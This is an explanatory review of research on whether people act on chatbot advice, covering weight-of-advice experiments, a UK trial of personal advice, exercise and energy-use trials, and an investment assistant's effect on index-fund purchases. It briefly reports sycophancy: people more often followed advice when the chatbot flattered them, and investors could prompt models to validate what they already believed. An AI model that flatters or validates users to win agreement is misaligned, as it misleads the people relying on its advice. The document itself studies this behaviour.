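# How advice from large language models changes what people do

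## What does it mean to follow a language model's advice, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People ask chatbots what to do about a rash, a pension or a marriage, and some doctors, recruiters and managers use recommendations written by a model. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers study whether this advice changes what people do. Their answers depend heavily on what they count as advice and what they count as following it.

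### What counts as advice

Advice is a recommendation to act. "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" is information, while "ask your doctor about another painkiller" is advice. An argument that a vaccine is safe is meant to influence what someone believes, and they may accept it without ever booking an appointment. These distinctions are rough, because ordinary conversations mix all three and people can also act on information alone.

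Advice also leaves the decision with the person who receives it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) distinguishes advice-only systems, which make recommendations and let the customer choose, from robo-advisors, which build a portfolio from facts about the customer and may trade on the customer's behalf.

### How many people ask for it

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. Of all adults, 20% use one to get medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Searching for information is more common, at 42%.

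Estimates of how many people use chatbots for advice depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults about eight specific health-related reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% named at least one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). A quarter of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is the reason closest to advice in the strict sense.

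British figures are similar. The communications regulator Ofcom reports in *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles* that 54% of UK adults use AI tools. For *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose*, the polling firm Verian interviewed 1,427 adults in December 2025. It found that 21% of them used AI tools for legal, financial or personal advice, as did 34% of those aged 18 to 34. In the 2025/2026 survey by DSIT, the British government's technology department, people most often named easier access to information or advice as a benefit of AI (47%), though 74% worried that the information might be inaccurate.

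The companies' own logs cover far more people but use broader categories. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, and practical guidance is among the leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In the usage data summarized in the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance made up around 29% of interactions, but that category includes tutoring, which alone accounts for roughly a tenth of all messages. OpenAI's guide to its usage statistics (2026) also combines requests for information and requests for advice in a broad category called "asking".

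A stricter definition of seeking advice gives a much smaller share of conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 38,000 qualified, or roughly 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The sample covers only Claude's users, who are not typical of the public, and automated graders sorted the conversations. Still, 6% of the conversations on a widely used chatbot involves a very large number of decisions.

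These figures don't show that anyone acted on the advice. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that a transcript cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists had a method for studying advice long before chatbots existed. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) first answers a question alone, often by estimating a number. The judge then sees an advisor's answer and gives a final one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, traces the design to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. Its standard result is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two:

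weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, reads advice of 60 and settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10/20 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the judge had stayed at 40 and 1 if the judge had moved to 60.

Rearranging the formula gives the final estimate as a weighted average, (1 − w) times the first estimate plus w times the advice, where w is the weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) relates this weight to perceived reliability through w = r / (1 + r), where r is how precise the judge believes the advice to be, relative to the judge's own estimate. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to r = 1, so the judge treats the two as equally reliable. As the weight approaches 1, r grows without limit, so on this reading a judge who simply copies the advice gives no credence to the first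 estimate.

A weight of 0.5 is the usual benchmark for sensible behaviour, because the errors of two independent and equally good guesses partly cancel. If the jar holds 52 coins, the guesses of 40 and 60 miss by 12 and 8, while their midpoint misses by 2. Most people give advice less weight than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

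The 0.39 may not apply to chatbots. Bailey and colleagues searched the literature in February 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They also counted any information from a person or an algorithm as advice, whether or not the advisor recommended anything. That includes a stranger's guess at the distance between two cities, which is very different from a half-hour conversation about whether to resign.

The formula gives no value when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, the ratio is unstable. A judge who starts at 40, reads 41 and ends at 43 gets a weight of 3. A judge who starts at 40, reads 60 and moves back to 35 gets −0.25, and researchers typically reset such scores to zero. Bailey and colleagues point out that this treats people who moved away from the advice as if they had ignored it, and biases the average upwards. The average can also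 hide differences between judges, a problem that Soll and Larrick noticed and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* discusses. If half the judges ignore the advice and half copy it, the mean weight is 0.5 even though nobody compromised.

Many real decisions, such as whether to have an operation, have no midpoint. For choices between two options, researchers instead count the share of people who switch to the advisor's option after first choosing the other. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer falsely labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their minds. The answers came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control their accuracy. The advice conflicted with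 the first answer on 39% of trials, and people switched on 58% of those, or about 22% of all trials. A switching rate therefore means little unless readers know which trials were included.

### Uptake and influence

Uptake means acting on advice. Influence is the difference between what a person does after getting advice and what they would have done without it. The two often differ. For example, a woman who has already decided to see a dentist might ask a chatbot, which recommends seeing one. If she goes, she has followed the advice, but it didn't influence her because she would have gone anyway.

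Researchers can't observe how the same person would act both with and without the advice, so they compare groups. They randomly assign people either to receive the advice or to join a control group, which gets no advice or has a different conversation. The control group shows what people do without the advice.

| Advice (invented figures) | Acted, advised group | Acted, control group | Influence |
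|---|---|---|---|
| See a dentist about a toothache | 80% | 75% | 5 percentage points |
| Move savings to a better account | 30% | 5% | 25 percentage points |

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. The savings advice changed five times as many decisions as the dental advice. A much larger share of people followed the dental advice, but 75 of every 100 people with a toothache would have gone to the dentist without it. Random assignment matters as much as the comparison, because people who choose to ask a chatbot about dentists are probably already more likely to go than people who do not ask.

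How a difference between groups can be interpreted depends on the control group. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, used two comparisons. Their participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after chatting with ChatGPT, chatting with another person, or receiving no advice. Comparing ChatGPT with no advice measures the conversation's whole effect, including the effect of thinking about the decision for a few minutes. The comparison with the human advisor measures only whether the source matters, so the difference would be zero if both advisors moved people equally.

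A control group can also detect effects that the weight of advice misses. Someone hesitating over a plan may carry it out because a chatbot approved of it. The weight of advice can't be calculated in this case because the advice matched the person's first answer, but more people will have gone ahead in the advised group than in the control group.

### What each outcome can prove

Researchers measure the response to advice by stated trust, intention, later self-report, incentivised choice or records of real behaviour, such as bank statements. This list runs from the weakest evidence about behaviour to the strongest.

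Stated trust is a rating of the advisor or the advice. In the donation experiment, people rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy and more rational than the human advisors, by nearly a full standard deviation on both scales. But donations averaged £25.80 after a chat with ChatGPT, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT's advice had no effect, since the data favoured "no difference" between ChatGPT and no advice by only about 2.4 to 1. The experiment is good evidence, though, that a large gap in ratings need not produce a large gap in behaviour. Preferences are not a safer guide to behaviour than ratings. Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, found that people used AI and human advice to a similar degree in incentivised investments even when they preferred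 human advice.

Ratings can still be useful. In the population quiz, the more people said they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the task, the more often they switched (a correlation of 0.58). But those who thought ChatGPT might be conscious reported more general trust in it and, if anything, switched slightly less.

An intention is at least about an action, but it is easy to state and may not be carried out. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 43% said they would use AI when deciding where to invest. That figure doesn't show how many will use it, let alone follow its recommendations.

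With later self-report, researchers go back to people after days or weeks and ask what they did. This lets them study decisions about health, careers and relationships that can't be staged in a laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice relies on it, as Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues note in *Tailored to you* (2026). But people can misremember, and they like to appear consistent. Researchers can measure the advice's influence by asking "Did you see a dentist?" but not by asking "Did you follow the advice?", because a control group that received no advice can answer only the first question.

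An incentivised choice is a choice in an experiment that has real consequences, usually money. The researcher observes the choice directly, so neither memory nor politeness can distort it. Greubel and colleagues had participants choose between two index-fund providers and included a group that received no advice, so they could measure the advice's influence directly. Such experiments differ from ordinary life because the stakes are modest, the experimenter sets the task, and participants choose within minutes of the conversation. They provide stronger evidence than self-report that advice changed a decision, but they are less informative about what the same person would do with a pension.

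Records of real behaviour, such as prescriptions, bank transfers and company accounts, avoid the problems of faulty memory and artificial tasks, but they are the scarcest kind of evidence. They also need a control group. Researchers may see from a hospital's records that doctors ordered the test a model recommended, but without a comparison they cannot tell whether the doctors would have ordered it anyway. A small randomised experiment can therefore provide better evidence of influence than millions of records of people doing what a model recommended.

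### Overreliance and underreliance

Whether people follow advice is a separate question from whether they should. Overreliance means adopting incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting or failing to use correct advice. Accepting every recommendation rules out underreliance, and refusing every recommendation rules out overreliance, so a warning label that reduces one error may increase the other.

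The population quiz shows that people can follow advice often without benefiting from it. Participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time and the advice 62.5% of the time, so the advice was right in only about half of the cases where they disagreed. Participants switched to the advice in most of those cases, and their final accuracy was 63.1%, which was not a significant improvement.

To score either error, researchers need to know which answer is right. Greubel and colleagues set the fees so that one provider leaves the investor with more money than the other whatever the market does. At the end of a five-day study with 992 participants, Akbulut and colleagues led people to believe that part of a bonus depended on giving plausible alternative uses for a household item, then checked whether they would accept impossible suggestions from an AI. Much of what people ask chatbots, such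 as whether to leave a partner, has no answer that researchers can mark as correct. For these questions, the best they can do is follow people afterwards and see whether those who received the advice are better off than those who did not.

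## Do people act on a chatbot's advice about their own lives?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about a hobby.

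### The UK trial

The researchers recruited a broadly representative sample online in July 2025. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that topic, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or had struggled to find the right job. Answering these helped them settle on one problem to discuss with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. The researchers told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution.

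GPT-4o received one of eight system prompts, the standing instructions that a user normally does not see. The prompts varied in their safety instructions, how actionable the advice should be, and personalisation, with two options for each (2 × 2 × 2). Under half the prompts, the model had to give only evidence-based advice, check for reasons against it and refer people to experts; under the others, it simply had to keep the user safe. The advice had to include specific steps, such as building a habit, under half the prompts, and could be anything a good friend might suggest under the rest. Half the prompts also contained the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

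A ninth group of about 250 people, the control, discussed a hobby or interest with GPT-4o, whose only instruction was to keep to that topic. The researchers assigned people to the nine groups at random, and 95% came back for the follow-up, with similar dropout in every group.

| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Personal advice, all eight versions | 75.6% |
| Personal advice with personalisation | 77.7% |
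| Personal advice without personalisation | 73.6% |
| Control group (hobbies) | 59.5% |

### Why the gap matters more than the headline

Nearly 60% of the control group, who chatted about a hobby, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The researchers had not instructed that chatbot to give advice, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Some people did take up a suggestion. Others may have misremembered, counted something trivial, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The people who received personal advice had the same reasons to say yes, so that group's 75.6% includes some of these answers too. Subtracting the control group's rate removes what the two groups have in common and leaves 16 percentage points, with a plausible range of 10 to 22.

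Those 16 points still don't strictly measure the influence of the advice, because each group reported on its own advice rather than on the same action. One person might have been thinking of a sleep routine and another of a new board game. The trial doesn't estimate how many people would have adopted the sleep routine without being advised to.

The gap understates how much people act on personal advice if many people in the control group really followed their hobby advice, because the subtraction removes those cases too. But it could also be too large, if people said yes more often because they had more suggestions to choose from. The personal-advice chatbots made far more suggestions per exchange than the hobby chatbot, and following one of them may have been enough for someone to say yes. Among all participants, those whose conversations contained more suggestions were more likely to report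 following the advice, although the researchers did not randomize the number of suggestions.

One result suggests that the advice had some influence. People were more likely to report following advice that they had rated as surprising straight after the conversation, and someone surprised by a suggestion was probably not already planning to carry it out. This is only a correlation, however. The strongest predictor was whether people said on the day that they intended to follow the advice, and those who did usually reported later that they had followed it.

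Personalisation was the only one of the three system prompt features that changed uptake, by about 4 points, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 8 points. Asking GPT-4o for specific, actionable steps made no detectable difference, perhaps because it tends to give them without being asked. All eight prompts, including the "non-personalised" ones, contained the problem the participant had chosen and what they had written about it, so the study did not compare personalised advice with advice based on no personal information. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that 4 points may be a lower bound, since commercial chatbots can draw on hundreds of earlier conversations.

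### Serious problems, high stakes and who followed

Of the people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. This was the lowest uptake of any group, and uptake was highest for problems of intermediate severity. To measure severity, the researchers combined each participant's own rating with one that GPT-4o made from the transcript.

Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the most important recommendation in each conversation and rate its stakes by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Uptake stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high. They conclude that users do not rely less on a chatbot when more depends on its advice, so developers should build in safeguards instead of counting on users to be careful.

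The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the wording suggests. The study didn't assign people to severe problems or weighty advice, so those who brought such problems may have differed in other ways, and the paper acknowledges that most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues. The estimated relationship between stakes and uptake was slightly negative, with a range that only just included zero, so a modest drop in uptake remains possible. Also, GPT-4o scored one recommendation per conversation, but participants reported whether they had followed "the advice" in general. Someone advised to look for a new job and take a daily walk could answer yes after two weeks of walking, without having looked for a job.

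People would not necessarily be making a mistake if they followed advice as often when the stakes were high as when they were low. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to call a doctor, following the advice is right, and ignoring it would be underreliance. The trial cannot show overreliance in serious matters, because almost none of the advice was bad.

Uptake also varied by topic, at 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically clear, and it may arise because changing jobs takes longer than going to bed earlier. All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, and the paper does not explain why, so the order of the topics is more informative than the exact figures.

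Religious believers, younger people and frequent chatbot users were more likely to report following the advice. The largest difference was for religious believers, at roughly 9 points when converted from the statistical model's estimate. Gender and education made no detectable difference. The researchers do not know why these groups differed. Younger people, for example, may trust chatbots more, or they may bring problems that are easier to act on.

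Overall sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, did not predict whether people followed the advice. When the researchers analyzed its components separately, they found that people more often followed advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them or sought their approval. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and testing whether flattery was the cause would require an experiment that varies it.

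### Did the advice make people feel better?

Before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up, participants filled in about ten standard questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and social life. The researchers combined the answers into a single well-being score.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to each group's starting score. This is a small difference, since such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1. Talking about a hobby seems to have cheered the control group up for a while, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the advice made people feel worse. By the follow-up, it had shrunk to 0.02 and was indistinguishable from zero.

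People who said they had followed the chatbot's advice felt better two to three weeks later than those who had not, by 0.11. This is not good evidence that the advice worked, because the same difference appeared in the control group, where it was 0.17. Following a suggestion about a hobby went with as much improvement as following one about a marriage or a career. A likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and start to feel better, whatever the suggestions are. People who want to please the researchers might also report both.

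Personalisation helped slightly here as well. At the follow-up, people with the personalised chatbot scored 0.05 higher than those with the non-personalised one, which brought them level with the control group.

Averages can hide individuals who do badly, so the researchers also counted the people whose answers moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, or clearly worsened. They made up about 6 to 8% of every group, including the one that talked about hobbies.

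Every participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, so the trial compares two kinds of conversation and cannot show whether either was better or worse than no conversation. Two or three weeks may also be too short for career advice to help, and a general well-being score could miss a narrower benefit, such as a better-written job application.

The absence of harm also depends on a safeguard that most chatbots don't have in this form. A second model checked every reply before the participant saw it, and if it flagged the reply as harmful, GPT-4o wrote another. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The safety-focused system prompts did not reduce the rate of such replies.

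The 0.09% counts only what the filter caught. To train the filter, the researchers had clinicians, career coaches and counsellors rate thousands of examples of advice, but the raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they ranged from 0.11 for mental health to 0.35 for medical advice. The researchers dropped the examples the raters disagreed on most. They tested the final filter only on clearly safe and clearly harmful advice, and it was right 96% of the time. Its accuracy is much less certain on borderline advice, which probably includes much of the bad personal advice.

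The trial also involved a single conversation with one model, in one country, with paid participants who mostly did not have an urgent problem. It is weak evidence about how a chatbot affects someone in distress who talks to it every night for months.

### Personalised advice over five days

Commercial chatbots increasingly store information about their users, so the 4-point effect of personalisation could grow with repeated use. Akbulut and colleagues tested repeated use in a five-day study in which participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers set the topics, which included how people show affection and how they set boundaries.

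The study compared three chatbots. The first started afresh each day, and the second received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. The third had a written profile of the participant from the start, which another model had produced from a long questionnaire about personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as knowing them considerably better than the first.

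After each conversation, people rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. The paper calls this "advice uptake", but the rating measures intention, and the researchers did not check what people did about their relationships.

Personalisation lowered this intention at first. After the first session, people with the memory chatbot scored 0.34 points below those with the non-personalised one, and people with the profile chatbot scored 0.39 below. Intentions then rose in all three groups, fastest with the profile chatbot. By the fifth day, the estimated gap between the profile and non-personalised groups had shrunk to about 0.2 points.

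Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know them before they are used to it. That might explain the result for the profile chatbot, but it poorly explains the result for the memory chatbot, which had nothing to remember on the first day. That day, the memory chatbot differed from the non-personalised one only in its instructions on how to personalise, so the wording of those instructions may have put people off, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote.

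Personalisation raised reported uptake in the UK trial but lowered stated intentions in the other study. The results may differ because the studies measured different things and because only the UK participants chose the problem themselves. Facts about a person's job and health are likely to be useful when that person has asked about insomnia, but may seem irrelevant when researchers have set the topic of affection. Together, the studies suggest that personalising advice about people's own lives has small effects, and that their direction may depend on how the developer does it.

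Personalisation also did little to make people accept bad suggestions. In the final task, people listed uses for a paperclip with help from an AI assistant. Those who had used the personalised chatbots accepted 0.12 to 0.17 more impossible suggestions on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of the plausible suggestions, those who had used the memory chatbot accepted about half a suggestion more on average, but this was one of many additional comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

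Over the five days, people rated whichever chatbot they used as more competent and more useful each day, and felt closer to it. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for personal advice than asking either a friend or an expert such as a therapist, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale for both. Comfort with asking other people fell among those who used the non-personalised and memory chatbots, but held steady among those who used the profile chatbot. The researchers attribute many of these changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how the ratings would have changed without one.

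### Behaviour measured by a watch or a meter

Both of these studies rely on what people say about acting on personal advice. Stated willingness can fade before people act. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier trial in which chatbot conversations strengthened people's intentions, but the gains were gone 45 days later and no group reported acting more. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, talking to ChatGPT had no detectable effect on how much people actually gave. A few recent trials have measured everyday habits with a device or a meter rather than relying on self-reports.

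In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested an exercise app with a chatbot coach called Beebo. The 54 participants were Apple Watch owners who were not very active and were at least considering a change. For four weeks, 26 of them used the full app and 28 used a version without a language model. Both versions let people make weekly plans, sent them reminders, and showed a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as they completed workouts. The researchers also had three months of earlier data from each person's watch.

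Activity rose in both groups. On average, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than before the study and exercised for 13 more minutes. The share who reached the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% with the chatbot and from 41% to 71% without it.

The number of people who exercised enough more than doubled with the full app, but most of this rise also happened in the control group, which did not have the chatbot. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the whole increase. The estimated gain in daily steps was 692 smaller with the chatbot, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could be zero. The gain also seemed to last slightly better from week to week with the chatbot, but this was equally uncertain. Jörke and colleagues point out that they would have needed hundreds of participants to detect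 a small difference, so the trial does not show that the chatbot was useless. It does make a large short-term advantage over a well-designed ordinary app unlikely.

The rise in both groups doesn't prove that the app worked, either, because no group went without an app. All the participants had also volunteered for an exercise study, knew that researchers could see their data and received at least $126, and any of those three things could have led them to walk more.

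The chatbot did seem to change how people thought about exercise. Their belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale with the chatbot and by 0.8 without it. People with the chatbot spent 5.6 times as long in the app and planned more varied workouts. In interviews, they often called Beebo supportive and said it helped them rearrange a plan when it rained or when they were tired. The researchers suggest that such attitudes may help people keep exercising in the long run, but the study lasted four weeks and could not test this.

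Beebo's style may partly explain why it did not get people to move more. Its designers based it on motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the coach draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of telling them what to do. According to Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work, one AI agent chooses from 11 conversational strategies, such as asking an open question, and a second agent then writes the reply. Some participants wanted firmer advice. One complained that Beebo "didn't really push me to do anything more", and another felt it was talking them out of exercising.

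Li and colleagues found a clearer effect with more direct advice. They recruited 233 students in Beijing dormitories and sent them weekly messages about their electricity and hot-water use for five weeks in the winter of 2024–25. One group received a text report on their recent use, and another received the same report as an image. The third group received the image report and suggestions that a language model wrote using facts about the student, their recent use and their earlier messages. A suggestion might be to take slightly shorter showers, with an everyday example and a rough estimate of the savings.

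Compared with the text report, the messages with suggestions cut electricity use by 0.56 kilowatt-hours per room per day, about 18% of what a room had used before the trial. The image report alone brought no clear improvement, so the suggestions probably account for the difference, rather than the new layout. Hot-water use also fell by about 10 percentage points more than with the text report, but this could have been chance.

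This is better evidence of changed behaviour than any answer to "did you follow the advice?", because students in every group reported the same thing, a number on a meter. But the students read the meters and entered the figures themselves, and those who had received energy-saving tips may have been more tempted to misreport them. In a pilot study, the researchers checked entries against screenshots and found no systematic discrepancies, but they did not collect screenshots in the main trial. They also excluded about a quarter of the students from the electricity analysis because their records had too many gaps or errors. Roommates share a meter, so the figures are for rooms rather than individuals.

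No group received generic energy-saving tips, so the trial shows that adding suggestions to a usage report can save electricity, but not whether the suggestions need to be personal or written by a language model. A trial in My Heart Counts, a health app from Stanford University (2026), makes a closer comparison for physical activity. Participants receive either AI-written messages matched to their readiness to change or generic reminders to walk, and switch to the other kind after a week. Because each person receives both, differences between people matter less than they did in the Bloom trial. However, a habit picked up in the first week may carry over into the second and make the two kinds of message look more alike in their effects than they are.

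## Does chatbot advice change what people do with their money?

Investors buy some of what a chatbot recommends, and researchers can now use brokerage records to measure how often. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studies customers of Mezzi, a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger's data link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades. Gupta, Baldinger's thesis adviser, reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that the data contain about 70,000 prompts with their answers, and several years of trades across each investor's linked accounts. Mezzi supplied the data, and Baldinger worked for the company as an unpaid contractor with no financial interest in it.

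The assistant often recommended index funds. An index fund holds all the stocks in a broad list, such as the largest US companies, so a buyer spreads money over hundreds of firms for a low fee. Finance researchers have long urged small investors to buy these funds instead of picking a few stocks, with limited success. Investors on the platform asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When investors mentioned no particular stock or fund, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds.

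Gupta reports that within ten trading days (about two weeks), investors had acted on 36% of the answers that contained a buy recommendation. This is about half the rate in the UK trial of personal advice, but people in that trial could say yes if they had tried any suggestion. The 36% counts each answer separately and requires a matching trade.

The 36% measures uptake and not influence, since some of these investors may have asked about funds they already bought regularly.

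### Comparing new users with later ones

Baldinger estimated the assistant's influence using staggered difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in investors' purchases after they started using the assistant and subtracts the change over the same period among people who were not using it. The subtraction removes changes common to both groups, such as those caused by a fall in the stock market or a burst of publicity for index funds. Investors started in different months (hence "staggered"), so those who had not yet started can serve as the comparison group for those who had.

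| Index funds' share of purchases (invented figures) | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who start using the assistant in July | 32% | 43% | 11 percentage points |
| Investors who start later | 36% | 39% | 3 percentage points |

The estimated influence in this example is 11 − 3 = 8 points. This estimate is right only if the two groups' purchases would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, though the groups don't have to start at the same level.

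Baldinger estimates that the assistant raised the share of purchases going to index funds rather than individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. According to Gupta, that is about 23% of the average share before people started using the assistant, which implies a rise from roughly 33% to 41%. The effect appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later. New purchases also had lower fees, and the part of their price swings due to particular companies rather than the whole market fell by 11 to 14%.

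Baldinger valued the change by calculating each investor's return loss, which is how much more they could expect to earn from a diversified portfolio with the same risk. The assistant reduced this loss by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 percentage points among the investors with the least diversified portfolios. On savings of $100,000, these reductions would be worth about $430 and $1,010 a year. These are expected gains calculated from what people held, so an investor could count as better off even if their actual returns fell.

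Before adoption, purchases by new users and by the comparison group moved in parallel. This makes it unlikely that new users were already gradually shifting towards index funds, but it doesn't rule out a sudden decision to change how they invest. For example, someone who decides to stop buying individual stocks might start using the assistant and buy an index fund in the same week. Their purchases would change in the month of adoption, as Baldinger found, even if the assistant had no influence on them.

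### The month the system prompt changed

A change that Mezzi made to the assistant provides a better test. In December 2025, the company rewrote the system prompt to encourage the assistant to recommend specific tickers, the short codes that identify stocks and funds on an exchange. It reversed the decision in January 2026. Gupta describes what happened to the answers and to the purchases:

| | Before the rewrite | While it was in force | After the reversal |
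|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming a ticker to buy | 18% | 33% | 6% |
| Funds' share of purchases | Starting level | Rose by 8 points | Fell by 8 points |

The new instruction encouraged the assistant to name securities, without specifying funds. Fund purchases presumably rose because most of the securities it named were funds.

The change in purchases after Mezzi edited its instructions is stronger evidence than the comparison of new and later users, because investors did not choose when the edits happened. In the earlier comparison, people may have started using the assistant at the same time as they decided to invest differently. The reversal also makes it less likely that a growing taste for index funds explains the results, since that could account for the rise in purchases in December but not for the fall after the instruction was removed.

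Part of the pattern could be seasonal, since investors may sell losing stocks for tax reasons or invest a bonus around the turn of the year. The size of the fall is also puzzling. The share of answers naming a ticker rose by 15 points and then fell by 27, so if purchases changed in proportion to recommendations, the fund share should have fallen by nearly twice as much as it rose. Instead, it rose by 8 points and fell by 8. Investors may have kept buying funds that the assistant had named earlier, or one of the estimates may be imprecise.

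The episode suggests that naming a product affects what people buy. Mezzi's instruction nearly doubled the share of answers that named something to buy, and people's purchases changed too. In the UK trial, by contrast, asking for specific steps made no detectable difference.

### Portfolio data and the popularity of one fund

Mezzi gives the model each investor's holdings, so the model can explain why a fund would suit that portfolio. Investors were more likely to act on answers that relied more on this information. Other personal information, such as the investor's preferences, had no detectable effect. Gupta concludes that the portfolio details persuade people, and that earlier advice to buy index funds failed partly because it seemed generic. He adds that newer models handle long inputs better and so make more use of the portfolio data.

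The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the advice had an effect, because nobody randomly assigned investors to more or less tailored answers. Someone who asks whether to swap half their shares in one company for a fund will get an answer full of details about their portfolio, but they were probably close to trading before they asked. The explanation is still plausible, and it could help account for the small effect of personalisation in the UK trial if personal details increase uptake only when they bear directly on the decision.

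The assistant's recommendations were also very concentrated. VTI, a Vanguard fund that tracks almost the entire US stock market, received 54% of them, although it holds only 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta suggests that the preference may come from Reddit, where Vanguard has many enthusiasts whose posts could have influenced the models.

VTI holds shares in thousands of companies, so this concentration doesn't expose an individual investor to the risk of owning a single stock. The risk is to the market for funds. If most investors consult a few similar models, an equally cheap fund could lose customers because it rarely appears in the models' answers. Gupta worries that models giving everyone the same advice will be a harder problem to deal with in finance than elsewhere.

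### When people ask about individual stocks

Chatbots can give much worse advice when people ask them to pick stocks. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models proposed undiversified portfolios that favoured large companies and stocks whose prices had recently risen, and they mainly chose companies getting a lot of media attention. These portfolios did not earn significantly more than stocks with similar characteristics. An investor who asks for five promising stocks may therefore end up with the kind of portfolio Mezzi's assistant was steering people away from.

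In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) found that language models can encourage people to invest in the stock market, but that users can also prompt the models to validate what they already want to believe. Baldinger had considered whether a sycophantic assistant would approve of investors' existing plans and leave their behaviour unchanged. On average, this did not happen at Mezzi, but its customers had linked their accounts to a wealth management service, so they may have been unusually willing to hear that their portfolios needed changes.

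Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT affects stock trading well beyond one platform. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research on trading around companies' quarterly earnings calls, when investors have to digest a lot of information quickly. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, small investors' trades have become more like those of professional institutions. Their trades also match ChatGPT's interpretation of the calls, and the match nearly vanishes during ChatGPT outages. Like Mezzi's change of prompt, outages help researchers because investors don't choose when they occur. However, an interpretation of an earnings call is closer to information than to advice, and unlike Baldinger's research, this work does not link individual conversations to trades.

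### Advice about household spending

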